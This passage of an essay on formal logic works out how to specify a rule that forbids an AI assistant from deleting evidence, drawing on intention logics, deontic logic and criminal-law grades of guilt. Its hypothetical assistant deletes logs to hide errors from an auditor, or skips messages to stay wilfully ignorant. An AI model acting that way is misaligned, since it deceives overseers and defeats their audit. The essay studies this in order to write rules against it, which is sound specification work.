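1. The error becomes hidden on every timeline compatible with the assistant's beliefs.
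2. The preferred timelines are among these, so Pref ◇Hidden(error) is true.
3. The assistant believes that the error is not hidden yet, so hiding it is an achievement goal.
4. Its certainty lasts until it believes that the error is hidden, so the goal is persistent.
5. It believes that its own deletion will hide the error, so I Hidden(error) is true.

The definition therefore wrongly makes this assistant intend to hide the error. The result changes if an email arrives before the deletion, suggesting that the auditor may have a copy of the log. Because the assistant only cares about the disk, some of the timelines it prefers are now ones where the error is never hidden. It has dropped the goal of hiding the error without believing that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is impossible. The goal was not persistent, so the assistant did not intend to hide the error.

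Rao and Georgeff object that this only helps if the belief about the side effect lapses at some point. Under the definition, two assistants in exactly the same state on Monday can also have different intentions that day, just because one receives an email on Tuesday. That makes the definition a poor basis for judging an assistant at the moment it acts.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the assistant can avoid intending the side effect even if the belief never lapses. Suppose there is one belief tree, with two futures. In one, the assistant deletes the log, which frees the disk and hides the error; in the other, it keeps the log. There are two intention trees, which also serve as the goal trees:

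- i1 is the part of the belief tree in which the assistant deletes the log.
- i2 is a tree in which deleting the log frees the disk but the error stays visible.

The logic allows i2 to be outside every belief tree. Each belief tree must contain a goal tree, but a goal tree doesn't have to be inside a belief tree. The same rule relates goal trees to intention trees. The disk becomes free in both i1 and i2, so the assistant intends to free it. The error stays visible in i2, so the assistant doesn't intend to hide it.

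However, the logic has no rule for when a model should include i2. Without i2, the same assistant with the same beliefs would intend to hide the error. The specifier can express the difference between the two cases, but needs information from outside the logic to tell whether a given assistant is innocent or guilty.

The protection also fails for consequences that hold by definition. Suppose the company adds an axiom that deleting the only record of an error counts as hiding it. The axiom holds in every tree, so it rules out i2, and any assistant that intends to delete the log also intends to hide the error. This is a form of logical omniscience applied to intention. The specifier can avoid it by stating the connection as a belief of the assistant rather than as part of the meaning of "hidden".

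According to *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff's logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis. The thesis holds that it is irrational to intend to do something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend to do something without believing that one will.

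### Some file or a particular file

"The assistant intends to delete a file" is ambiguous in the same way as "Ralph believes that someone is a spy":

- I ∃*x* (File(*x*) ∧ Deleted(*x*)): the assistant intends that some file or other be deleted.
- ∃*x* (File(*x*) ∧ I Deleted(*x*)): there is a particular file that it intends to delete.

If the disk is full and the assistant hasn't decided what to remove, it may have one intention tree in which it deletes f1 and another in which it deletes f2. The first formula is then true and the second false. A rule against intending to delete any file the assistant believes is evidence doesn't apply yet, even if it believes f1 is evidence.

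The assistant normally has to settle on a file before it can issue a command. Rao and Georgeff observe that an agent with several possible actions can't act intentionally until it chooses one. They also mention changing the axiom that links intention to action so that the agent picks one of its intended actions arbitrarily. The assistant could then delete f1 without ever specifically intending to delete it, so a company that uses this version should apply its rule to the deletion as well as to the intention.

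An intention can also leave the action unspecified. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the assistant can intend to hide an error before it has decided how. Creel and colleagues add a stronger kind of intention, which requires a particular action that the agent believes is about to bring about the outcome.

The words "hide something" raise the same issue. Suppose the assistant hasn't read the files in a folder but wipes it so that the auditor won't find any errors there. There may be no particular error that it intends to hide, so ∃*y* I(Error(*y*) ∧ Hidden(*y*)) is false. Moving the quantifier inside doesn't help, because I ∃*y* (Error(*y*) ∧ Hidden(*y*)) is also false if the assistant's intentions are compatible with there being no errors. What it intends is that any error be hidden:

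I ∀*y* (Error(*y*) → Hidden(*y*))

But this formula is also true of an honest assistant that intends to correct every error. Its intention trees contain no errors, so the一claim that every error in them is hidden is trivially true. The specifier can exclude this case by adding ¬I ¬∃*y* Error(*y*), which means that the assistant doesn't intend there to be no errors.

An intention can also concern something that doesn't exist, such as the imaginary letter to a supplier. Rules about existing files don't cover this letter, but the formula I ∃*x* (Letter(*x*) ∧ Deleted(*x*)) can still be true, because it only requires a deleted letter in each intention tree. An intention to write a report must also take this form, because the report doesn't exist yet and may never exist.

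Rao and Georgeff also distinguish between succeeding at an action, failing at it and not attempting it. If the assistant issues a command to delete the imaginary letter, the command fails, but the assistant has still attempted the deletion. A company can therefore forbid the attempt by using done(*e*), which covers both success and failure, instead of succeeded(*e*).

### Intention as the reason for a choice

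*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, which is close to what "in order to" means. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed under that action. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still have a reason to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

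They state the definition in a structural causal influence model. This is a graph whose nodes are the agent's decision, other facts about the world, and utilities, which are numbers measuring how good the result is for the agent. Arrows in the graph show what depends on what. Functions give the details, and a probability distribution covers the facts that nothing else in the model determines. A policy is a rule for choosing the decision from the information available. An agent with policy π intends a set of outcomes if they belong to a set *Y* that meets two conditions:

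1. There is an alternative policy whose expected utility, with the outcomes in *Y* fixed as they would have been under π, is at least as high as the expected utility of π.
2. No smaller set would do.

The second condition excludes side effects. Suppose an assistant can either keep the log or delete it, and deleting it lowers utility by 1. The table shows the utilities for three assistants that value free space and a hidden error differently.

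| What the assistant values | Delete | Keep, with space guaranteed | Keep, with hiding guaranteed | Keep, with both guaranteed | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space: 2, hiding: 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Freeing space |
| Space: 0, hiding: 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Hiding the error |
| Space: 2, hiding: 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Both |

For the first assistant, guaranteeing the space is enough to make keeping the log at least as good as deleting it. The hidden error does not need to be in the set, so it is a side effect, however certain the assistant is that it will happen. The third assistant has two reasons to delete the log, and keeping the log becomes as good as deleting it only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so the assistant intends both.

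Intended effects include means as well as ends. If the assistant hides the error only to get a clean audit report, it still intends to hide it. (A later section deals with harm used as a means.) Ward and colleagues' definition captures what lawyers call direct intent, not indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects. A company that wants the rule to cover the first assistant can forbid any deletion that the assistant believes will hide an error, without mentioning intention.

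The full definition also takes account of circumstances, so a failed attempt doesn't count as intentionally causing the outcome. Suppose the second assistant doesn't know whether the auditor has a copy of the log. Deleting the log hides the error only if there is no copy, so only then has the assistant intentionally hidden it. The rule about deleting "in order to" hide something should cover both cases. A specifier could instead ask whether the assistant, following its policy, would intentionally hide the error in any of the circumstances it considers possible.

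Ward and colleagues prove that, under the definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, so an agent can't intentionally cause something it believes it can't influence. They also show that intentionally causing an outcome requires a path in the graph from the decision through the outcome to a utility. Conversely, for any graph with such a path, there are functions and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes the outcome.

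The model has to represent how the agent sees the world, because the agent may not know that two descriptions refer to the same person. Names inside a belief need care for the same reason. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle, but in his own model the pedestrian is someone else, so he didn't intentionally kill the pedestrian or his uncle.

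A second version of the definition uses only the agent's behaviour. The agent intended an outcome if fixing that outcome in advance makes it change its policy, subject to the same requirement that no smaller set would do. The two versions agree if the agent always chooses a best policy, whatever outcomes are fixed, and changes its policy only for strictly higher utility. Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to an agent trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour, so it intended to get the coin.

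A test on the language model GPT-4 gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. If GPT-4 had not recognised the instructions, the naive conclusion is wrong. The counterfactual test requires changing only the outcome, but changing a prompt can easily affect other things too.

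### The complaint against BDI logics

Ward and colleagues object that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as primitive and don't easily accommodate statistical learning, which makes them unsuitable for assessing the intentions of machine learning systems. Rao and Georgeff do treat intention as primitive, but Cohen and Levesque do not. A logician could also reply that every account takes something as given. The table above takes as given what each assistant values and what it believes its deletion will do, which are much the same as preferences and beliefs. The behavioural version avoids this but requires strong assumptions about how well the agent adapts.

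The second point is stronger. A trained model doesn't come with a list of intention trees, and neither logic provides a way to find them. But Singh notes in *Semantical Considerations on Some Primitives for Agent Specification* that a logic of time alone does not distinguish what an agent intends from what happens accidentally. A specification with a rule that depends on this difference needs a symbol for intention, even if we need experiments to find out whether an agent has that intention.

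The causal definition can't replace the language the rule is written in, because it covers only a single decision and a fixed set of variables, and has no quantifiers to express "for every file" or "anything the auditor might find". A specifier could combine the two by keeping I in the formula and using the counterfactual test to decide when I Hidden(error) is true, but would then have to drop some axioms. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends every logical truth, but under the causal definition it can't intend any, because nothing it does could make a logical truth false.

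## Stating a prohibition

The clause about belief ends in F Delete(*x*). Standard deontic logic (SDL) interprets O (obligatory) and F (forbidden) in terms of ideal alternatives to the actual world. If *d* is the statement that the assistant deletes the ledger, then F *d*, or equivalently O ¬*d*, is true when the assistant deletes the ledger in none of these alternatives. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) applies the same truth condition in the situation calculus, a formalism for reasoning about how actions change things, with situations in place of worlds.

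Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the modal logic KD (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Deontic Logic*). Necessitation and axiom K together give inheritance, the principle that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. Axiom D, O φ → ¬O ¬φ, ensures that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. SDL omits axiom T, O φ → φ, because agents break rules and what ought to be true may be false.

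### Rules for after a violation

A company that forbids deleting the ledger will also want to say what the assistant must do if it deletes the ledger anyway. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty rule, and SDL handles such rules badly. In Roderick Chisholm's example from 1963, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go. An office that worries about stray copies of confidential files might have a similar set:

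1. The assistant must not delete the ledger: O ¬*d*.
2. It ought to be that if the assistant doesn't delete the ledger, it keeps no copy: O(¬*d* → ¬*c*).
3. If the assistant deletes the ledger, it must keep a copy: *d* → O *c*.
4. The assistant deletes the ledger: *d*.

These sentences state a sensible policy and an unfortunate fact, but in SDL they are contradictory. Sentences 1 and 2 imply O ¬*c* by axiom K, sentences 3 and 4 imply O *c*, and axiom D doesn't allow both to hold.

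The specifier could move the operator in sentence 2 or sentence 3, since English leaves its position open. None of the four combinations works:

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬*d* → ¬*c*) | *d* → O *c* | The set is contradictory |
| ¬*d* → O ¬*c* | *d* → O *c* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| O(¬*d* → ¬*c*) | O(*d* → *c*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬*d* → O ¬*c* | O(*d* → *c*) | Both of these redundancies |

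The redundancies are as bad as the contradiction, because if O(*d* → *c*) follows from the ban on deletion, so does O(*d* → ¬*c*), and so does an obligation to post the ledger on the internet if the assistant deletes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes the same dilemma for SDL and similar systems, in which the formulas either contradict each other or fail some other reasonable condition, such as independence.

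James Forrester's gentle murderer puzzle requires even fewer assumptions. Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Similarly, suppose the assistant must not delete the ledger, but if it does, it must delete it recoverably (*r*), and it does delete the ledger.

1. O *r*, from *d* and *d* → O *r*.
2. O(*r* → *d*), by necessitation, because deleting something recoverably is a way of deleting it.
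3. O *d*, from lines 1 and 2 by axiom K.
4. Line 3 contradicts O ¬*d*, by axiom D.

Giving the duties different dates might rescue Chisholm's set, with the duty to have a copy beginning only when the duty not to delete has lapsed. This doesn't help with Forrester's set, because the deletion and the manner of deletion happen at the same moment.

The trouble arises because contrary-to-duty obligations refer to sub-ideal circumstances, as van der Torre and Tan put it, while SDL's arrows lead only to ideal worlds. The assistant deletes nothing in those worlds, so they contain no information about how it should behave after a deletion.

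### Conditional obligation

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O with a two-place operator. O(ψ/φ) means that ψ is obligatory given φ. In place of a single class of ideal worlds there is a ranking, and O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ is true in all the best worlds where φ is true. The unconditional O ψ looks at the best worlds overall. For the office, the specifier could rank four worlds from best to worst:

1. The assistant keeps the ledger and makes no copy.
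2. It keeps the ledger and makes a copy.
3. It deletes the ledger and keeps a copy.
4. It deletes the ledger and keeps no copy.

The best world overall has no deletion, so O ¬*d* is true. The best world without a deletion has no copy, so O(¬*c*/¬*d*) is true, and the best world with a deletion has a copy, so O(*c*/*d*) is true. All three remain true if the actual world is number 4. They are independent, since swapping worlds 3 and 4 makes O(*c*/*d*) false and leaves the other two true. Forrester's set works the same way, with recoverable deletion ranked between no deletion and permanent deletion.

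*Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) says that a translation into logic should be consistent whenever the original sentences are consistent on a common-sense reading. The ranking meets that standard here, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant must keep a copy now that it has deleted the ledger, even though O(*c*/*d*) is true. If *d* and O(*c*/*d*) together imply O *c*, Chisholm's contradiction returns, because the best world overall has no copy and so O ¬*c* is also true. If they don't, it is hard to see what the conditional obligation is for.

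In *Extensionality vs Intensionality*, Parent and Pichler (2025) report that deontic logicians widely agree on a compromise for contrary-to-duty obligations: O ψ follows from O(ψ/φ) only if φ is settled, meaning the agent can no longer avoid it. Until the assistant has committed the deletion, its duty is simply not to delete, and afterwards it must have a copy.

This works, but it has an odd side effect. Once the deletion is settled, the assistant deletes the ledger in every world still under consideration, including the best ones. O *d* is then true and O ¬*d* is false, so the formulas no longer show that the assistant did anything wrong. The company has to evaluate the ban at a moment when the assistant could still comply, or record violations separately. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a system with additional operators for actual and potential obligations, so the description can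 keep a duty that an agent can no longer fulfil.

Conditional obligations also don't extend automatically to more specific conditions. The inference from O(B/A) to O(B/A ∧ C), which Parent calls strengthening of the antecedent, has to fail, because otherwise the general ban O ¬*d* would imply O(¬*d*/*d*). So O ¬*d* doesn't imply a ban on deleting the ledger when the disk is full. If the company wants that ban, the ranking also has to put keeping the ledger above deleting it among the worlds where the disk is full.

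### Outcomes, actions and agency

A prohibition on *d* can concern an outcome (the ledger is gone), an action (running the delete command), or an agent's bringing the outcome about, and the letter alone doesn't show which. Goranko (2020) holds that replacing von Wright's operators on kinds of act with operators on statements made some of the paradoxes worse.

A prohibition of an outcome is F Gone(ledger), evaluated as before. It mentions no agent.

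Dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about computer programs, is well suited to prohibiting actions. In dynamic logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every way of performing the action α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one way. If V means that a violation has occurred, one can define "α is forbidden" as [α]V, which means that every way of doing α leads to a violation. Suppose the assistant can delete a file permanently or move it to a recycle bin, and only permanent deletion leads to V. Then [delete]V is false, so deletion in general is not forbidden, although ⟨delete⟩V is true. The company has to forbid permanent deletion specifically. Also, [delete]V is trivially true if the assistant can't delete the file at all.

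Fengkui Ju and Karl Nygren choose "some way" instead, in a paper in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues. They define an action as forbidden if at least one way of doing it is illegal. Deletion is therefore forbidden in the example, and an impossible action is never forbidden. They acknowledge that "every way" is closer to the traditional definition. "Some way" may be better for a cautious company, though it also stops the assistant from using the recycle bin.

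Ju and Nygren attach legality to whole sequences of states, which helps when an agent tries to undo an action. If V describes only the state after an action, an agent that deletes the ledger and then restores it may end in a state without V, even though the deletion alone would have led to V. Ju and Nygren discuss an optional principle that makes the whole sequence forbidden if the deletion is forbidden. It is named after Robin Hood: if taking money from the rich is forbidden, so is taking it and then giving it to the poor.

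Logics of agency have an operator for "sees to it that", or stit. In these logics, time branches into possible futures, and an agent's choice at each moment rules out some of them. Stit(*a*, φ) is true if φ is true in every future that *a*'s choice leaves open, whatever other agents do. The prohibition is then F Stit(*a*, Gone(ledger)).

Suppose the assistant shares a folder with a separate clean-up agent, and a manager checks at the end of the day whether the ledger is gone. The table shows whether the assistant breaks each of the three prohibitions that day.

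| What happens | F Gone(ledger) | Ban on the delete command | F Stit(*a*, Gone(ledger)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean-up agent deletes the ledger, and the assistant does nothing | broken | kept | kept |
| The assistant irrecoverably overwrites the ledger with blanks | broken | kept | broken |
| The assistant deletes the ledger, but a colleague chooses to restore it | kept | broken | kept |
| The assistant moves the ledger to a temporary folder, and the clean-up agent chooses to empty that folder | broken | kept | kept |

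Under the outcome version, the assistant violates the prohibition in the first row because of something it didn't do. A ban on one command doesn't cover the overwriting. The stit version does, but it doesn't cover the last row, because the clean-up agent could have left the temporary folder alone, so the assistant's choice didn't guarantee the loss. Two agents can therefore lose a file between them without either one seeing to it that the file is lost. A company that worries about this needs a prohibition that applies to groups of agents, or a ban on risking the loss.

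The simple stit condition also errs in the other direction, by counting outcomes the agent can't prevent. If someone has scheduled an unstoppable wipe of the whole server for tonight, the ledger will be gone in every future, so the assistant "sees to" the loss whatever it chooses. The usual remedy is deliberative stit, which adds the requirement that φ not already be settled.

F Stit(*a*, Gone(ledger)), which forbids the assistant from removing the file, also differs from O Stit(*a*, ¬Gone(ledger)), an obligation to see to it that the ledger is not gone. This obligation requires the assistant to protect the file from others too, so the assistant has violated it in the first row of the table. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) has a dedicated operator for what a particular agent ought to do, which combines with the stit operator to express duties of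 this kind.

McNamara (2004) describes an obligation in between, which requires an outcome and belongs to a particular person but doesn't require that person to act. On his definition, it is obligatory for John Doe that *p* if, necessarily, all the demands on John Doe are met only if *p*. A company could make the assistant answerable for the ledger in this way and not care whether the assistant protects it or asks the clean-up agent to.

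The office assistant's rule is about what it does, so the stit version is closest to the ordinary meaning of "delete". It corresponds to what *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) calls causal responsibility, which means being the material author of a state of affairs. An agent can be causally responsible without acting knowingly or intentionally. The action version is much easier to compare with a log, and a company could use it if the company also lists overwriting and similar commands.

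### If the ledger is attachment 3

If deleting the ledger is forbidden, and the ledger is attachment 3, then deleting attachment 3 seems to be forbidden too, since there is only one file and calling it something else doesn't make the deletion allowed. The corresponding inference fails for belief.

Parent and Pichler defend the general view that an obligation holds however the people involved are described. For example, if the Pope ought to bless the pregnant woman, José is the Pope and Marie is the pregnant woman, then José ought to bless Marie. They cite the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, who held this view about the person who has the obligation, and they extend it to everyone the obligation affects. The view applies just as naturally to files that an obligation affects.

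Substitution has apparent counterexamples. Suppose the file in the deletion queue ought to be deleted, and someone has put the ledger in the queue by mistake. Substitution then implies that the ledger ought to be deleted. An anonymous referee raised a similar objection to Pichler and Parent's earlier paper, *Perspectival obligation and extensionality in an alethic-deontic setting*, which used the example that the Pope ought to live a life of exceptional sanctity. If José is Pope but ought not to be, it is doubtful that he has this duty. That paper considers allowing substitution only where the identity itself is permitted, which would protect the ledger because it ought not to be the queued file. The later paper replaced the example because the sentence about sanctity is really a generic statement about popes. Similarly, "The file in the queue ought to be deleted" is a rule about whatever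 someone properly puts there, so the specifier should write it with a quantifier and a condition.

The more serious threat is a paradox that Lou Goble found. If substitution is valid inside O and the rest of the logic is unchanged, everything true is obligatory. Parent and Pichler's version of the argument starts with any truth φ, for example that the assistant has deleted the holiday rota, and the assumption that the ledger necessarily exists.

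1. The ledger is the thing that is the ledger and is such that φ. (This is a clumsy description of the ledger, but a correct one, because φ is true.)
2. It ought to be that the ledger exists, because what is necessary is obligatory in these logics.
3. It ought to be that the thing that is the ledger and is such that φ exists, by substitution.
4. If that thing exists in a world, φ is true there. So O φ, by inheritance.

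The assistant was therefore obliged to delete the rota simply because it did so. It also follows that no agent can break a rule. If O φ were true and φ false, ¬φ would be true and hence obligatory, but axiom D rules out φ and ¬φ both being obligatory. Goble's argument resembles the one with #*p* for belief, but here the specifier wants to keep substitution. Giving it up for O wouldn't be enough to prevent the collapse anyway, because Parent and Pichler show that the collapse also follows if substitution is valid for "necessarily".

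Their answer, which develops Goble's, is to evaluate an obligation from the perspective of the world in which it holds. Each formula inside O is true or false relative to two worlds. One supplies the facts, and the other determines what the names refer to. Suppose "ledger" and "attachment 3" both name f1 in the actual world, *w*. In the only ideal world, *v*, the email has different attachments, so "attachment 3" names f2. In *v*, the assistant deletes f2 but not f1.

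- If names refer to different things in different worlds, as they did inside B, F Delete(ledger) is true and F Delete(attachment 3) is false, because the assistant deletes f2 in *v*.
- On the perspectival account, both names refer to f1, their referent in *w*. The assistant doesn't delete f1 in *v*, so both formulas are true.

The perspectival account has the same effect as using the assignment operator to look up every name before going to the ideal worlds, but it builds the lookup into O. It also makes sense of a rule such as "the leaked file ought not to have been leaked". If the description picks out a file separately in each ideal world, the sentence requires a file that is both leaked and not leaked. On the perspectival account, the sentence is about the file that actually leaked, and is true if that file stays private in the best worlds.

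Goble's argument now fails at step 4. The long description refers to f1, because f1 fits it in *w*, but f1's existence in *v* does not determine whether φ is true there. Inheritance now holds only for implications that remain valid when every name and description in them is replaced by a new variable. Here the replacement gives "If *z* exists, then φ", which is not valid, so inheritance does not justify the step.

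The drawback is that one can no longer reason freely from an obligation to its logical consequences when the obligation contains names. Parent and Pichler show that their axioms are sound but leave open whether they are complete, so some valid inferences may have no proof. I think this drawback is acceptable for a specification, because otherwise an assistant could escape a ban by using another name for the file.

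Substitution inside F also confirms that the rule stated by name contradicts itself in the two-file model. The company can avoid the contradiction by dropping the words "and permitted otherwise". The belief about attachment 3 then triggers F Delete(attachment 3), and substitution gives F Delete(ledger), so the ban covers f1 under every name. The company still has to limit which names can trigger the ban, or "the smallest piece of evidence" will cause the same problem as before.

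### Prohibitions for every file and every agent

Scope matters inside obligations as it does inside beliefs. Suppose there are two backup copies of the ledger, and the assistant must keep at least one:

O ∃*x* (Copy(*x*) ∧ Keep(*x*))

This doesn't imply ∃*x* O(Copy(*x*) ∧ Keep(*x*)), that there is a particular copy the assistant must keep. In some ideal worlds the assistant keeps only the first copy, and in others only the second. Neither deletion is therefore forbidden on its own, but deleting both is. A program that approves deletions one at a time must check what the assistant has already deleted. If the company wants every copy kept, it should write ∀*x* (Copy(*x*) → F Delete(*x*)).

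A rule for many agents also has to show whose duty it is. *Reasoning with rules and rights* argues that merely adding quantifiers to SDL can't capture general obligations such as the traffic rule that every driver must give way to a driver coming from the right. The formula O ¬Delete(*a*, f1) means that it ought to be the case that assistant *a* doesn't delete f1, but it doesn't specify whether the duty belongs to *a* or to a supervisor who should have restricted *a*'s access.

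Term-modal deontic logic attaches the bearer to the operator, just as term-modal logic did with the believer. Stef Frijters's paper in the volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues uses two forms:

- Oₓ φ: *x* has an obligation that φ. This is true if φ is true in every world where *x* has fulfilled all its obligations.
- Oₓʸ φ: *x* has an obligation towards *y* that φ. This is true if φ is true in every world where *x* has fulfilled all its obligations towards *y*.

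With *s* for the supervisor, Oₐ ¬Delete(*a*, f1) and Oₛ ¬Delete(*a*, f1) are now different statements, and either can be true without the other. A general ban on deleting ledgers becomes:

∀*x* ∀*y* ((Agent(*x*) ∧ Ledger(*y*)) → Oₓ ¬Delete(*x*, *y*))

The directed form can express rights. Frijters analyses *a*'s right to vote as an obligation that everyone else has towards *a* not to prevent *a* from voting. Similarly, an auditor's right to inspect the ledger is an obligation that every other agent has towards the auditor not to prevent the inspection.

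Directed duties can conflict. For example, the assistant may owe it to a customer to delete a record and to the auditor to keep it. The formulas for these two duties are consistent by themselves, since each has its own set of worlds. They become contradictory if the specifier adds both the axiom that an obligation towards someone is also an obligation overall and the axiom that no agent's overall obligations conflict. Frijters treats both axioms as optional. A company that expects such conflicts should leave out at least one axiom and decide separately which duty takes priority.

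Frijters also proves that one can translate these logics into ordinary modal logic with a special predicate Q. If Q(*a*) means that *a* has fulfilled its obligations, Oₐ φ becomes □(Q(*a*) → φ), where □ means "necessarily". The idea goes back to Leibniz, who analysed the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do. A specifier therefore doesn't need an entirely new kind of logic to reason about who owes what to whom.

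Frijters's logics have rigid names and no descriptions such as "the thing that is the ledger and is such that φ". Substitution is therefore valid everywhere, and Goble's argument fails at its first step. A company that identifies every file and agent by a permanent number can use this simpler logic for its prohibitions. If its rules also use descriptions such as "the ledger" or "attachment 3", the company needs something like the perspectival account, or a step that replaces each description with a number before the rule applies.

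## Combining belief, intention and prohibition in one rule

So far, B has been outside F in the clause about belief. English also allows other arrangements of the same operators, and which assistants violate the rule can depend on the arrangement.

### Four readings

For any file *x*, a specifier might write:

- The conditional ban, B Evidence(*x*) → F Delete(*x*): if the assistant believes that *x* is evidence, deleting *x* is forbidden.
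- The combination ban, F(Delete(*x*) ∧ B Evidence(*x*)): deleting *x* while believing that it is evidence is forbidden.
- The believed ban, B F Delete(*x*): the assistant believes that deleting *x* is forbidden.
- The purpose ban, F(Delete(*x*) ∧ I Hidden(*y*)): deleting *x* with the intention of hiding *y* is forbidden. Here I has to mean the intention with which the assistant deletes *x*, or one secret plan would taint every deletion.

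A statement that the assistant believes deleting the file is forbidden describes the assistant's belief but does not itself forbid the deletion. The assistant can hold that belief and still delete the file. A company that only checks whether its assistant answers questions about the rules correctly has confirmed, at most, that the assistant holds the belief.

Three runs show how the readings differ:

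- Forgetting: at nine o'clock the assistant concludes from an email that file 17 is evidence. At ten it clears its working memory, and the belief goes too. At eleven it deletes file 17 in a routine clean-up.
- Disk space: the assistant believes that file 17 is evidence and that deleting it is forbidden, but deletes it because the disk is full.
- Calendar: the assistant deletes a calendar entry so that the auditor won't learn of a meeting. It doesn't think the entry is evidence, but it believes that this deletion is forbidden.

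| Run | Conditional ban | Combination ban | Believed ban | Purpose ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | broken | met | not met | met |
| Disk space | broken | broken | met | met |
| Calendar | met | met | met | broken |

The forgetting run separates the conditional and believed bans from the combination and purpose bans. The disk-space run separates the two remaining pairs, the conditional ban from the believed ban and the combination ban from the purpose ban.

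In the table, the forgetful assistant breaks the conditional ban. This is true only if the ban, once triggered at nine, stays in force after the assistant loses the belief. If the ban ends when the belief does, the conditional and combination bans prohibit exactly the same deletions.

Even then, the two bans have different consequences. Suppose the assistant believes that file 17 is evidence, but in every ideal world it lacks this belief and deletes the file. The combination ban is true, because no ideal world contains both the deletion and the belief. The conditional ban is false, because the assistant has the belief but F Delete(file 17) is false. To derive a ban on deletion from the combination ban, the specifier needs a further premise, such as O B Evidence(*x*), a duty to have the belief. This duty might apply whenever the assistant has read the auditor's request. The combination ban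 is equivalent to O(B Evidence(*x*) → ¬Delete(*x*)), so adding O B Evidence(*x*) and applying axiom K gives O ¬Delete(*x*).

Without such a duty, the assistant can meet the combination ban by dropping the belief. It can also avoid triggering the conditional ban by acting early enough and never opening the auditor's emails. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) notes that people who avoid knowledge because they suspect it would get them into more trouble face heavier penalties than people who lack it for innocent reasons.

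A company can forbid the assistant to skip a message *m* in order to avoid learning that file *x* is evidence: F(Skip(*m*) ∧ I ¬B Evidence(*x*)). Like other purpose bans, this one is hard to check. Changing the condition on deletion works better. The cautious rule from an earlier section forbids deleting any file that the assistant has not ruled out as evidence, so its condition is ¬B ¬Evidence(*x*). An assistant that avoids finding out still may not delete the file, so it has a reason to open the message.

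### Grades of guilt

Legislators have long had to choose which mental state a prohibition requires. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence towards every material element of the offence. The law determines which of the four is required for each element. The assistant's rule also has several elements: an act (the deletion), a circumstance (the file is evidence) and a result (the auditor can't find something). Each may require a different state of mind.

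An agent can intentionally do something prohibited without wanting every element of the offense. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, a person intends a result if causing it is their "conscious object", but for a circumstance, it is enough to be aware of it or believe that it exists. An assistant can therefore intentionally delete evidence without wanting the file to be evidence, as long as it knows or believes that it is.

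*Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (Broersen, 2010) matches each grade of mens rea to the violation condition of a different type of obligation. If *g* means "the ledger is gone", then in stit notation F Stit(*a*, *g*) forbids agent *a* from removing the ledger, while F K Stit(*a*, *g*) forbids only removing it knowingly. An assistant that removes the ledger by accident violates the first rule but not the second. The mental condition, K, is within the scope of F, as in the combination ban.

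Ramírez Abarca gives a formula for each grade. For each formula, the table lists the state of mind it requires about the outcome and the closest matching condition in a rule about deletion.

| Grade | State of mind about removing the ledger | Nearest condition in a deletion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | The assistant knows that it is removing the ledger and intends to | I Hidden(*y*) |
| Knowingly | It knows that it is removing the ledger | B Evidence(*x*) |
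| Recklessly | It believes that its action might remove the ledger | ¬B ¬Evidence(*x*) |
| Negligently | A reasonable agent *r* would have known that the action removes the ledger | Bᵣ Evidence(*x*) |
| Strict liability | None, but the assistant removed the ledger and could have seen to it that the ledger stayed | None |

¬B ¬Evidence(*x*) matches recklessness only loosely. It covers any file about which the assistant has the slightest doubt, whereas *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The paper's example for an organisation that relies on automated systems is running a process despite clear evidence that it is unreliable.

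The formulas for acting purposely and knowingly also contain a condition similar to the believed ban, since they require the agent to have known beforehand that the outcome was prohibited. The definitions that Ramírez Abarca takes from criminal law mention conduct, results and circumstances, but not knowledge of the prohibition. Because of the extra requirement, an assistant that hasn't been told about the rule can knowingly wipe the ledger without counting as having acted purposely or knowingly under these formulas. That may be fair when assigning blame, but it leaves a gap in a specification meant to protect evidence.

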